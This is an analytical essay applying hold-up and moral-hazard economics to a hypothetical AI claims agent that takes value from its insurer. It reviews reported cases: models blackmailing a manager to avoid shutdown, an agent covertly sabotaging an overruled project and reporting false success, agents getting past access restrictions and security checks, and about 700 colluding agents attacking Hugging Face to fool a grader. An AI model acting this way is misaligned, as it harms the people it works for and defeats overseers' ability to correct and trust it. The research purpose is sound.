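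In general, the agent can take no more than the replacement threshold or the cost of the cheapest measures that would stop it, whichever is smaller. If retraining cost $24,000 and stopped all the taking for 24 months, the limit would be $1,000 a month. If a single free instruction did the same, the limit would be zero. The full $5,000 is at risk only if correcting the agent costs at least as much as replacing it, which is more likely if the insurer has reorganized its work around the agent's conduct, as it did with the assessors.

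*The agent drifts without aiming at anything.* Its methods may wander away from what the insurer wants. The insurer uses the same threshold whatever the cause, so it also tolerates up to $5,000 of drift, but nothing pushes a drifting agent towards that limit. If drift is equally likely to cost any amount up to $10,000, and the insurer corrects nothing and replaces only the agents that cost it more than $5,000, it keeps half of them. Those agents cost it $2,500 each on average. With a threshold of $7,000, it keeps 70% of them, at an average loss of $3,500.

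A comparison of many firms could therefore show larger losses where switching costs are higher, even if no agent was aiming at anything. Drift can be told apart from aiming only by what a single agent does. A drifting agent that costs $2,000 a month still costs $2,000 when the threshold rises. Schelling warns that an observer can seldom tell whether someone is using a tactic deliberately, by intuition or by accident, and an outsider looking at one arrangement with an assessor would have the same difficulty.

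### Is this only moral hazard?

Part of the insurer's loss is what economists call moral hazard. It occurs because the insurer can't see everything its agent does, and better monitoring would prevent it. An insurer that overlooked a fifth of the taking lost $6,250 a month, and seeing everything would reduce the loss to $5,000. Further monitoring wouldn't reduce the remaining $5,000, which the insurer knowingly accepts because correcting or replacing the agent would cost at least as much.

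The models of Hart and Moore and of Hart and colleagues support this answer, because value is lost in both even though each side can see what the other is doing. Hart and colleagues describe the smaller role of incomplete information as the main novelty of their theory. But in both models the problem is that a court can't verify what the parties see. The insurer doesn't need a court to deal with its own agent. It fails to act because correction is costly, not because it lacks proof.

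Economists disagree about how separate hold-up and moral hazard are. In *The Firm Is Dead; Long Live the Firm*, a review of Williamson's book on the firm, Alchian and Woodward (1988) tried to bring both into one theory of opportunism. They call a resource *plastic* if its user can choose among a wide range of legitimate decisions, according to the blog post *Plasticity and Asset Specificity* (2007). A truck or a research laboratory is highly plastic, while a steel mill can make little besides steel. Plastic resources are harder to monitor because a bad decision can look like a reasonable one. The claims agent is both specific to the insurer and highly plastic, so the insurer may face hold-up and moral hazard at once.

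Klein (1996) contrasts hold-ups with moral hazard. He thinks hold-ups occur when market conditions change so much that a relationship leaves its *self-enforcing range*, within which neither side gains by holding up the other. Something similar could happen to the insurer if the best rival to its claims agent left the market and the next best would net only $12,000 a month. Replacing the agent would then be worth $8,000, and the threshold would rise from $5,000 to $7,000. The insurer would have $2,000 a month more to lose, even though the agent had hidden nothing and the insurer's monitoring was as good as before.

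Moral hazard and hold-up therefore respond to different changes, and an insurer could test for them by first checking every decision the agent makes, then lowering the cost of switching without changing the checks. For example, it could connect and test a rival in advance and keep it ready. If moving then cost only $24,000, or $1,000 a month, the replacement threshold would fall to $2,000. Before the insurer corrects or replaces anything, the loss should change as follows.

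| Cause of the loss | The insurer starts checking everything | A rival also stands ready |
|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | Falls towards zero | No further change |
| Hold-up | Remains at up to $5,000 | Falls to at most $2,000 |
| Drift | No change | No change |

The order matters because hidden misconduct may also depend on the cost of switching. An agent that cheats only when nobody is looking runs less risk of being replaced if replacing it is expensive. If the insurer made switching cheaper while its monitoring was still poor, the loss might fall whether it came from hold-up or hidden misconduct, so the result would not distinguish between them.

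The test also requires the agent to know that a rival is ready, since otherwise it has no reason to take less. The insurer would have to tell it, or run two copies and tell only one. If the informed copy's conduct improved and the other's didn't, the agent was responding to its own replacement threshold. If neither changed, drift would be one explanation, but the agent may also not have understood or believed the message.

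## What have AI agents been observed to do?

No published study seems to tell one copy of an agent that a replacement is readily available, withhold this from another copy, and compare their conduct. The nearest evidence comes from bargaining games, simulated companies, and data and incidents that AI developers have disclosed. To support the account of the claims agent, this evidence would have to show an agent taking value to further some goal of its own, and taking more when it is harder to replace. Bargaining hard for a principal doesn't show this, and ignoring an instruction doesn't show it by itself.

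### A hold-up game played by AI agents

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, had two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, play a version of the printing press problem. One agent, the seller, can adapt a unit of equipment for the other, the buyer, at a cost of $8,000. The buyer values the unit at $10,000 without the adaptation and $22,000 with it, so adapting it creates a net gain of $4,000. Nobody else would pay anything for the unit. The buyer can see whether the seller has adapted it, but no court can verify this.

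Once the seller has spent the $8,000, it is in the press owner's position and will accept almost any price, so a seller that foresees this won't adapt. One remedy is an option that lets the buyer purchase at $15,000 and rules out any other sale. The plain unit is worth less than $15,000, so the buyer uses the option only if the seller has adapted. The seller therefore earns $7,000 by adapting. In theory the remedy fails if the buyer can let the option lapse and name its own price.

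Yao and colleagues compared their agents with people who played the same kind of game for euros in an earlier laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz.

| Terms | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| $15,000 mentioned as a common price, binding nobody | not tested | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
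| Option at $15,000, no other sale possible | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, but the buyer may offer its own price instead | 67.2% | 0% |

The AI agents played 288 games under each set of terms. Sellers adapted in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games with no contract, a reference price or a renegotiable option. Under the fixed price, every buyer refused to sign, since a seller with a guaranteed price has no reason to adapt. One seller explained its choice not to adapt under the renegotiable option: "the buyer gains more by declining the option and offering about 0".

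Hoppe and Schmitz thought a renegotiable option helped people because the contract price shaped what each side felt entitled to, which is Hart and Moore's idea of a reference point. The AI agents showed no sign of this, and a non-binding mention of the $15,000 price also changed nothing.

No seller adapted without a binding option, so the games never showed how a buyer would treat an adapted unit. The researchers therefore asked separate buyer agents what they would pay for one. Every buyer offered at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. When the researchers tripled all the numbers, making the unit worth $66,000, the offers still did not exceed $1,000.

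Yao and colleagues tested whether the agents were simply recalling the textbook answer that an option protects investment. They set the option price above the cost of adapting but below the value of even the plain unit, so the buyer would buy in any case and adapting would only add to the seller's costs. All 48 sellers in those games declined to adapt. To test whether the agents were following their instruction to maximise profit, the researchers deleted it, and the sellers adapted in exactly the same cases as before. However, the remaining prompt still named the agent's principal and set out the payoffs, which gave the agents a strong hint about what to aim for.

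These results show that current models can work out how much they can demand from a party that has already invested, and can foresee someone else doing the same to them. They don't show that a model would do this for its own benefit, because all the money went to the principals.

A less capable agent may take much less than it could. In another part of the study, the agent played a buyer that invested and then named the price, and a simple program played the seller. Opus and Sol made the best possible choice every time. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, gave up an average of $88,900 out of a possible $137,000, mostly by offering far more than the program would have accepted. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up $31,800. But Opus and Sol were shown all the payoffs, whereas the claims agent would have to estimate what its insurer would lose by switching.

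Yao and colleagues did not vary the cost of switching. In all their games the adapted unit is worthless to anyone else, so the seller always has the worst possible alternative. Suppose a second buyer would pay $5,000 for the adapted unit and nothing for the plain one. The first buyer would then have to offer about $5,000, which doesn't cover the cost of adapting, so the seller still shouldn't adapt. If the second buyer would pay $9,000, the seller should adapt every time. In a laboratory study with people that Yao and colleagues cite, outside options had less effect than theory predicts. Investment stayed too low when an outside option should have solved the hold-up problem, and hold-up did less harm than expected when the outside option shouldn't have solved it.

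*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) reports that self-interested agents do poorly in a bargaining test when the two sides are in unequal positions. In this test, agents must often bear a cost before they see any benefit. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) tested expert agents selling to buyers who knew less than they did. The experts cheated by default and when told to pursue their own economic interest, but they were more honest when told to care about others. The buyers mostly looked at prices and failed to punish the cheating. This is moral hazard rather than the capture of quasi-rents, because the buyers lost money through ignorance and not because leaving was costly.

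### Simulated threats

In 2025 Anthropic tested what AI models do when they face replacement. According to The Decoder, it put 16 models from several developers to work as email agents in simulated companies, with access to sensitive data and no human oversight of their messages. In one scenario, a model learned that a manager was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 drafted an email threatening to reveal the affair unless the manager dropped the plan, although nobody had told it to do anything malicious. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates from 79% of runs for DeepSeek-R1 to 96%, but these rates appear to cover only five of the 16 models.

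In a more extreme version, the model could cancel an emergency alert needed to save the executive's life. Most models were willing to let the executive die if they faced replacement and had a goal that conflicted with the executive's. Anthropic described that setup as "extremely contrived", and critics have said much the same about the blackmail scenario. Fortune also reports that the threats became more sophisticated when the models had access to corporate tools and data.

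Blackmail of this kind differs from standard hold-up because the model's leverage came from a secret, so a company that could replace the model at no cost would have been just as vulnerable. But the threat makes switching riskier for the manager, who decides whether to switch. A claims manager with a secret to protect might keep an agent that cost the insurer $9,000 a month, well above its $5,000 threshold, because the insurer would lose the money, while exposure would hurt the manager. The simulations don't show how much this matters, because their reported design doesn't vary what a replacement would cost the company.

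Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, instead attribute the blackmail mostly to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and included little guidance on how to act as an agent with tools. They think the model relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, treating the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acting as an AI in such a story would.

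Most of these researchers work for Anthropic, whose model misbehaved, but they have some experimental evidence for their explanation. The model misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Anthropic also trained a model on documents about its principles for Claude and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

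An agent that captures quasi-rents responds to the cost of replacing it, while a model acting out a story responds to the story's cues, so a higher replacement cost would affect it only by changing the plot. The two explanations therefore lead to different predictions about an ordinary month of claims handling, when nobody is planning a shutdown and there is no secret to exploit. The Next Web (2026) objects that the role-playing explanation offers little comfort because the harm is the same, which is true for the victim of the blackmail.

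Newer Claude models do much better on the blackmail test. The Next Web reports that every one since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence of how it behaves in other situations, because Kutasov and colleagues say that Anthropic trained it and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to those in the test. Sonnet 4.5 also had a blackmail rate near zero, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. In their experiments, training a model on examples of refusing to misbehave cut the misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. Adding the model's reasons for refusing cut it to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma worked equally well with a small fraction of the data.

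Later models may also have read about the published test during training. Kutasov and colleagues avoided this problem by experimenting on models that predate the test's publication, but it is hard to avoid when testing a new model.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models from six developers for failures. One of its scenarios is closer to the claims agent's situation than the blackmail scenario was. The agent has worked for two months on a fictional research project at an AI company and has become "de facto technical lead through competence, not formal appointment". In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it has real authority. The team plans to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. The agent has objected that this would leave the model unable to withdraw its consent, and the human project lead has overruled it.

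Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the work in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. In one run it reported that the job had succeeded, although the change the team wanted had never taken effect. It admitted what it had done only when the project lead asked directly. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs. The other ten models never acted covertly in their 200 combined runs, but they interfered openly in 70 of them, for example by putting the work on hold and telling the team.

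These agents took discretion by overriding a decision their principal had already made, without first making any demand. An open intervention harms the principal less than a covert one, because the team can reverse it the same day. If Gemini had succeeded in concealing its interference, the team would have relied on a result it had not obtained.

The scenario supplied much of the motive, though, because the agent read a history in which it had already raised the objection. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and refined this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they warn against using the results to rank models. Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. It acted covertly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, a difference too small to show whether its suspicion affected its behavior. The agent was equally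 important to the project in every run, so the experiment can't show whether an agent that was easier to replace would have interfered less.

Lynch and colleagues also mention a case of pressure outside a simulation. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. He didn't depend on the agent and lost nothing by refusing its work, so there was no quasi-rent for it to take. An agent can apply pressure where nobody has made a specific investment, so a threat alone is poor evidence of hold-up.

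### Autonomy that users grant

Data on ordinary use don't depend on contrived scenarios. Anthropic has published figures on Claude Code, its agent for writing software. Users can approve each action or let the agent run on its own. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and grant more autonomy as they gain experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, top users let the agent work for more than forty minutes at a stretch.

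These data are what we would see if an agent gained autonomy the way the claims agent did, by giving its reviewers nothing to worry about for months, but also if the agent were simply good at its job. The Decoder lists growing trust, more ambitious tasks and a better product as likely reasons for the longer sessions. Anthropic adds, in text reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default, so some of the increase may come from users changing the setting to what they had wanted all along. The users who stay for hundreds of sessions also probably liked the agent from the start.

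Experienced users still supervise the agent. Digital Watch reports that they interrupt it more often than beginners do, while The Decoder describes the difference as small. They seem to have stopped approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. A firm that reviews claims once a month instead of every ten days doesn't get this protection.

The developer also affects how much autonomy users give. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains why the company made a mode with less manual approval standard on several of its plans. Users approved 97% of the requests they saw, which Anthropic takes as a sign that manual review can become a habit. It also says that the new mode did at least as well as manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who use it complete about 25% more units of work. These figures come from the company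 that sells the product, and the approval rate doesn't show whether users were careless, since most requests were probably harmless.

An agent could also earn autonomy, but current products don't make this automatic. Su (2026) points out in *Incentive-Responsive Agents* that in personal agents such as Meta's Muse, the user sets the permissions, and the agent's record doesn't directly change them. The agent's conduct can affect its permissions only by changing the user's opinion of it.

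The autonomy in these data is probably easy to take back, because a user can restore manual approval by changing a setting. An agent that misused its freedom could therefore take very little before losing it. Taking back autonomy would be harder for a user who had lost the ability to review the agent's code, much as the endoscopists in the Polish study may have lost some of their skill.

Trust and dependence both tend to grow with use, so the number of sessions can't be used to tell them apart. Anthropic could compare equally experienced users who differ in how hard it would be to switch agents, such as those whose project notes work with any agent and those whose notes work only with Claude Code. If the second group gave the agent more autonomy after similar results, dependence would be a more plausible cause. The published figures don't include this comparison.

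### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In several incidents in 2026, agents took access or discretion that nobody had granted them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internally used model that could work alone for very long periods. In one case, staff told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The public benchmark it was working on asked participants to publish their results, and the model spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access so that it could publish them. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem, worked around a security check that blocked it, and told the user it was doing so.

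OpenAI suspended access to the model. It then trained the model to stay within its limits over long runs, added a monitor that follows the work from start to finish and can pause it, and restored limited access. OpenAI says it has seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the weeks since.

Most of this conduct served the user's task, so the agent took access without taking value for itself. Forgetfulness explains some of it. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and that training them to remember better improved their behavior. An agent that wanted more access for its own sake would have had little reason to change when its memory improved. Forgetfulness is a less likely explanation for one minor incident, in which the model noticed that a resource was missing, began exploring its user's other machines, and tried to reach some that belonged to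 other employees, without a good reason.

OpenAI did not vary the cost of replacing the model, but its response shows why that cost matters. OpenAI could suspend the model because only a limited group of staff used it. An insurer that used the same model to process all its claims would have had to weigh suspending it against a backlog of unprocessed claims.

In a much larger incident in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could break into software when some of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700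 of them had joined the attack.

Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it, not to steal the answers. The agents already had a way to produce the answers but wrongly thought the grader would reject any answer they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Many had tasks that a flaw in the test made impossible, so they couldn't pass honestly. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment.

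*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) also describes agents that ended their own runs early so that others could learn from the result. Cotra found the agents eager to help one another even when it did nothing for their own tasks. One reader of her essay suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found these methods useful. Both explanations fit much of the evidence, but the simpler one doesn't easily explain why some agents gave up their own chance of passing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the same findings, adds that the agents rarely seemed to want to deceive people. When they tried to alter records of their own actions, it was mostly to fool the grader.

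Of all these incidents, the attack gives the best evidence of agents pursuing an outcome their principal doesn't want. The agents wanted a passing score even if they lacked the skill OpenAI was trying to measure. The attack also weakens Klein's claim that large groups find it hard to collude. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and they soon divided up the work.

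The incident is still not hold-up, because Hugging Face had made no investment in these agents and had no dealings with them that it could end. OpenAI could have stopped any of the runs and lost very little, so its replacement threshold was close to zero. The agents went far beyond that threshold because nobody stopped them in time, which makes the problem one of monitoring and containment. The evidence is limited because Wijk and colleagues covered only 7 to 13 July, and they had so many transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

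In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model tended to do more than it had permission to do, without checking back first. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. OpenAI judged it more deceptive than its predecessor.

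The model may have picked up this habit from being made more persistent. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it had become better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it is difficult to make a model push through obstacles while staying within its permitted scope. Such a habit would be a kind of drift, though towards finishing tasks rather than at random.

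OpenAI has not yet established the cause, and neither account gives rates that can be compared with those of earlier models. The decision was also easier for OpenAI than it would have been for a customer, because no customer had yet built anything around the new model and OpenAI could keep selling its existing ones.

### Experiments on the cost of replacement

Nobody in these cases varied how much the principal would lose by replacing the agent, and no published experiment seems to have done so. Su comes closest, with a model of a personal agent that keeps its memory, permissions and record from one task to the next. In that model, the agent works harder if it puts more weight on the future of the relationship, and the principal can increase that weight by letting the agent keep its identity and memory. The model includes replacement only as the extreme case in which the future has no weight.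 The result does not depend on what the principal would lose by replacing the agent.

Su also tested two language models on 60 tasks in 240 runs. Describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. Giving them more computing capacity raised success on the hardest kind of task from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Telling an agent that a rival is ready to replace it may therefore not change its conduct, even if the claim is true. But Su measured success at short tasks, not how much value the agents took for themselves, so such prompts might still matter in a longer relationship. Su's results about long relationships come from a simulation that specified how the agent responds to incentives, so they can't show how a real agent would respond.

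An experiment on replacement cost would need more runs than Lynch and colleagues used. Suppose that an agent exceeds its instructions in 35% of runs when it is cheap to replace and in 55% when it is expensive (invented rates). If the cost made no difference, a gap that large would still appear by chance about one time in five with 20 runs of each kind, but less than one time in a hundred with 100 runs of each. The researchers would also have to build the cost into the agent's working environment, for example by giving it notes and programs that a successor could use in some runs but not in others. If they only stated the cost in the prompt, a model that treats prompts as stories might respond to the statement as a hint about the plot rather than to the cost itself.

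## Does competition between AI systems remove the surplus?

The claims agent can take $5,000 a month only because the insurer would lose that much by switching to a rival, and competition between AI systems should shrink that loss. An insurer that wants a second skilled claims handler has to find one or spend years training one, but it can copy an AI agent in minutes, and several developers sell models of similar ability. Carlier and Davidson suggest in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* that AI agents may face stiffer competition than workers do, because copying an AI system is much easier than teaching a person, and that this would limit the agents' rents. They quote Biais and Landier's *The (ir)resistible rise of agency rents* (2013), in which a hypothetical employer auctions a task among otherwise identical agents and chooses the one with the smallest rent.

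If a rival as good as the claims agent cost nothing to install and took nothing itself, the replacement threshold would be zero, and the insurer could switch as soon as the agent took a dollar. Competition therefore removes the surplus only if switching is cheap and the replacement takes less than the current agent.

### The exchange between Hanson and Christiano

Carlier and Davidson were responding to a dispute about how much AI agents might take. In *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people could gradually lose control. They might give AI systems goals that are easy to measure, such as fewer reported crimes, and end up with fewer reports but no less crime. Training might also produce systems that seek influence, because doing well in training is a good way to gain it. Christiano expected such systems to spread unless competition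 or a deliberate effort suppressed them.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists had already studied this kind of problem at length. He found it plausible that rents grow in proportion to the value of the work, so that agents who produce twice as much take about twice as much and leave their principals better off. He knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal, and suspected that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with abler advisers. He argued that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different must show why.

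Christiano told Carlier and Davidson that he didn't expect unusually large rents. He thought people would probably be richer in absolute terms, much as a rising China makes Americans richer. But AI systems would accumulate influence from ordinary rents, people's share of influence over the future would shrink, and a later conflict could leave people worse off. Carlier and Davidson conclude that the economics of agency can help estimate the rents but not what AI systems would do with them.

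They also doubt that existing models reveal much about the size of the rents. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out unpleasant surprises. Hanson answered that people can make this kind of complaint about any theory. He also said they had overstated his position, since he had made a claim about the burden of argument and had not called the literature strong evidence against high rents.

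Two items on Hanson's list of what makes agents difficult have opposite implications for copies. Agency is harder when agents are more unique, so copies should make it easier. It is also harder when agents can easily coordinate, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were dividing up the work within hours.

An auction also works only if the insurer can tell which agent takes least. Christiano warns that if systems that "seem nice and straightforward" get more influence, seeming so becomes the best strategy for gaining it. A week's trial would show the insurer only how each candidate behaves during a trial. An agent that took nothing that week and $5,000 a month afterwards would beat a slightly less capable honest one.

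Even an agent that wanted to compete on this point has little to offer. A human supplier who expects a customer to become captive can charge a low introductory price, which gives the customer some of the later gain up front. The claims agent has no money to offer. Its developer could cut the price, but the developer doesn't receive what the agent takes, so it has no reason to pay for the agent's chance to take it.

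### Complex work and older rivals

Carlier and Davidson expect larger rents where tasks are complex and opaque, because the principal finds such tasks harder to monitor. In *Endogenous Agency Problems and the Dynamics of Rents* (2020), Biais and Landier let agents choose this complexity themselves. In their model, complex tasks may be more productive but also bring larger rents, so agents prefer to acquire complex skills. Competition from older agents only partly limits this, because young agents have longer careers ahead and are easier to motivate, which makes older agents imperfect substitutes for them. Each generation can therefore choose more complexity than the last, and rents gradually rise.

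The claims agent's predecessor is last year's version. It has no career that could end, but it is less capable. Suppose it would net the insurer $13,000 a month, take nothing for itself, and cost $1,000 a month to restore because it fits the existing connections. The current agent could then take at most $3,000 a month, which is the $2,000 difference in ability plus the cost of going back. The older version limits what the current agent can take only while the developer keeps it available and it can read the current agent's notes. The current agent could therefore weaken this competitor by making its notes harder to read.

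### When the replacement takes as much

The $5,000 threshold in the keep-or-replace game assumed that the replacement would take nothing. Suppose it would instead take r each month. The insurer gets $15,000 − t if it keeps the claims agent and $14,000 − $4,000 − r if it switches, so it switches only if t is greater than $5,000 + r.

The cheapest replacement is a copy of the claims agent with the same notes, which might cost almost nothing to install. But a copy that behaves the same way also takes t. Switching would leave the insurer with what it has now, less any cost of switching, so the threat of replacement places no limit on t. The only remaining limit is the insurer's option to do without AI, which nets $4,500 a month. The agent can take up to $10,500 before the insurer prefers that option.

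| What the insurer could switch to | Net after switching | Most the claims agent can take |
|---|---|---|
| Rival that takes nothing | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Rival that takes $2,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 |
| Weaker rival that nets $11,000 before moving costs and takes nothing | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| Copy that takes the same amount | No more than it has now | $10,500 |

The third row shows that a mediocre but honest rival still helps the insurer. A rival that takes more than $5,500 is no use, because the insurer would be better off without AI.

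Buying from a different developer doesn't solve the problem if both developers' agents take as much as they can. The claims agent can take up to $5,000 more than the rival before the insurer switches. If moving back also costs $4,000 a month, the rival can then take up to $3,000 more than the claims agent before the insurer returns. The agents can't both be at these limits, so each agent's taking lets the other take more, until both reach the point where the insurer would rather do without AI. They don't need to communicate for this to happen, but it would fail if one of them took less than it could get away with.

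An insurer that expected to lose $10,500 would not install the agent, since it would keep only $500 a month after paying for the installation. It would install the agent if it expected to lose no more than $6,500. If the loss then turned out to be between $6,500 and $10,500, the insurer would regret installing the agent but still keep it.

Carlier and Davidson suggest that people who couldn't enforce their terms on AI systems would promptly notice and stop using the systems. A reader replied that people might keep using them if the losses were smaller than the benefits. The insurer is in this situation whenever its loss is below $10,500, even if it has noticed the full loss.

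### Cheap copies and expensive alternatives

Copying the software is only part of the cost of replacing an agent. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, argues that firms get the most from AI agents only after changing their "architecture", meaning relatively fixed things such as communication norms, managers' skills and informal agreements with partners. He compares agents with the motor vehicle: a farmer in 1885 might have foreseen driving to market, but the larger gains came from the tractor, which needed new ploughs, grain silos, bigger farms and mechanics.

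Bryan uses the comparison to explain why agents will spread slowly, but it also applies to replacing them. A firm that has changed its architecture to suit one agent may have to change it again for another. A copy fits the existing arrangements because it behaves like the original, but that also means it would take as much of the surplus. An agent with different habits might take less, but that is the agent that costs $96,000 to install. The low price of a copy is therefore a poor guide to the cost of a replacement that would help.

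The evidence on how much agents from different developers differ is mixed so far. In the test where an AI agent's team overruled its objection, Gemini 3.1 Pro often hid its interference, while most of the other models never did. An insurer using Gemini could have avoided the problem by switching to one of those models. In the earlier blackmail test, however, models from several developers made threats in most of their runs. Anthropic's explanation was that its model had picked up the behavior from ordinary text, and this would apply to any developer that trained on similar text.

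The insurer can learn about this by giving the same closed claims to agents from two developers and having experienced handlers judge the results. If both agents skip the same evidence checks, neither puts much competitive pressure on the other.

### Discipline that doesn't depend on a better rival

Partial restriction limits what the agent can take even if every available agent would take as much as the current one. The caps, reviews and checks that stop the four kinds of taking would still cost the insurer $2,900 a month. This limit doesn't depend on the market, so it stays at $2,900 when the replacement threshold rises from $5,000 to $10,500. But the insurer must be able to see what to restrict. An agent that learned to take value in a fifth way could keep taking it up to the replacement threshold.

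Retained staff lower the ceiling itself. Suppose the insurer spends $1,000 a month to keep a few experienced handlers working on ordinary claims, and this would let it net $8,000 a month without AI. Staying with the agent now leaves $14,000 − t, so the agent can take at most $6,000. For $1,000 a month, the insurer has cut its greatest possible loss by $4,500. (A standby agent from another developer can serve the same purpose, if it takes less.)

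The ceiling can also rise. Before installing the agent, when its staff still handled claims every day, the insurer estimated that doing without AI would net $4,500. If it now had to recruit and train claims handlers, doing without AI might net only $2,000, and the ceiling would be $13,000. An insurer that has let its handlers go therefore depends more on finding an honest rival than one that has kept them.

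### Discipline through wages

Market prices may restrain AI agents even when firms don't replace them. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a working paper by an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines this in a model of many small, identical firms. Each firm owns AI capacity A. Its agent puts an amount a to useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner then hires workers, knowing the agent's goal but unable to enforce how it uses the capacity.

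The agent chooses b to maximise

m(X)·Π(A − b) + f(b)

Here Π is the firm's profit, X is the total amount that all agents divert, and m(X) is the share of profit that the owner expects to keep after a possible economy-wide loss. The function f(b) is a *proxy score*, an apparent achievement that the owner wouldn't pay for. Pinter sets it to ψ·log(1 + b/b₀), where ψ is the weight the agent puts on the score and b₀ governs how quickly extra diversion stops adding to it. An agent that diverts some capacity does so up to the point where

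m(X)·Π′(a) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

The left side is the expected profit lost by diverting one more unit, and the right side is the gain in the proxy score. If the left side is larger even when b is zero, the agent diverts nothing, so it can have a misaligned aim without acting on it. The claims agent in the keep-or-replace game gained only from what it took. Pinter's agent also values the firm's profit, and prices can discipline it only for that reason.

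If agents everywhere divert more, firms have less useful AI for their workers, so they want fewer workers at the going wage. The number of people looking for work is fixed in the model, so the wage falls until firms hire them all. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which discourages further diversion.

With Pinter's illustrative parameters, halving useful capacity would cut both output and the wage by about 13%. If the wage stayed the same, the scarcity of useful capacity would make its last unit about 59% more profitable. The fall in the wage brings the increase to 74%. Most of the discipline in this example therefore comes from scarcity within the firm, and the rest from the labour market.

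### How a common loss can undo the discipline

Diversion in the model also raises the probability of an event that destroys part of every firm's output. Pinter expects this link because an agent's unauthorised actions can harm other firms, as in the Hugging Face attack, and because a disruption at one firm can spread through systems that others share. The probability of the event is q = 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is total diversion and ξ measures how sensitive the risk is to it. If the event happens, firms keep a fraction ρ of their output, so the expected share they keep is m = 1 − q + ρq.

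The loss reduces profit but not the proxy score, just as a coding agent gets credit for passing a test today whatever happens to the firm's income later. An agent that expects others to divert a lot expects useful work to bring in little, so it diverts more itself. This feedback works against the discipline that prices impose. If it is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion.

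Pinter gives an example with A = 1, ψ = 0.023, ξ = 5 and a common event that destroys 99% of output. Three levels of diversion are consistent with what agents expect of one another. The other columns follow from the formulas.

| Capacity diverted | Chance of the common loss | Share of profit the owner expects to keep | Output before any loss (100 = no diversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3% | 14% | 86% | 99 |
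| About 35% | 83% | 18% | 92 |
| About 87% | 99% | 2% | 66 |

The middle outcome is unstable. If agents expected slightly more than 35%, they would divert more than they expected, and repeatedly revising their expectations would take them to 87%. If they expected slightly less, the revisions would take them to 3%. The same firms, technology and agents can therefore end up at either stable outcome, depending on what the agents expect.

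The result is sensitive to the parameters. In this example, agents divert nothing when ψ is below about 0.017, and only the high level remains when ψ is above about 0.027. If the agents expected a fixed probability of loss, there would be a single outcome. The feedback would also disappear if the common loss reduced the proxy score by the same proportion as profit. An agent whose score depended on its firm's survival would be easier to discipline than one that received its score immediately.

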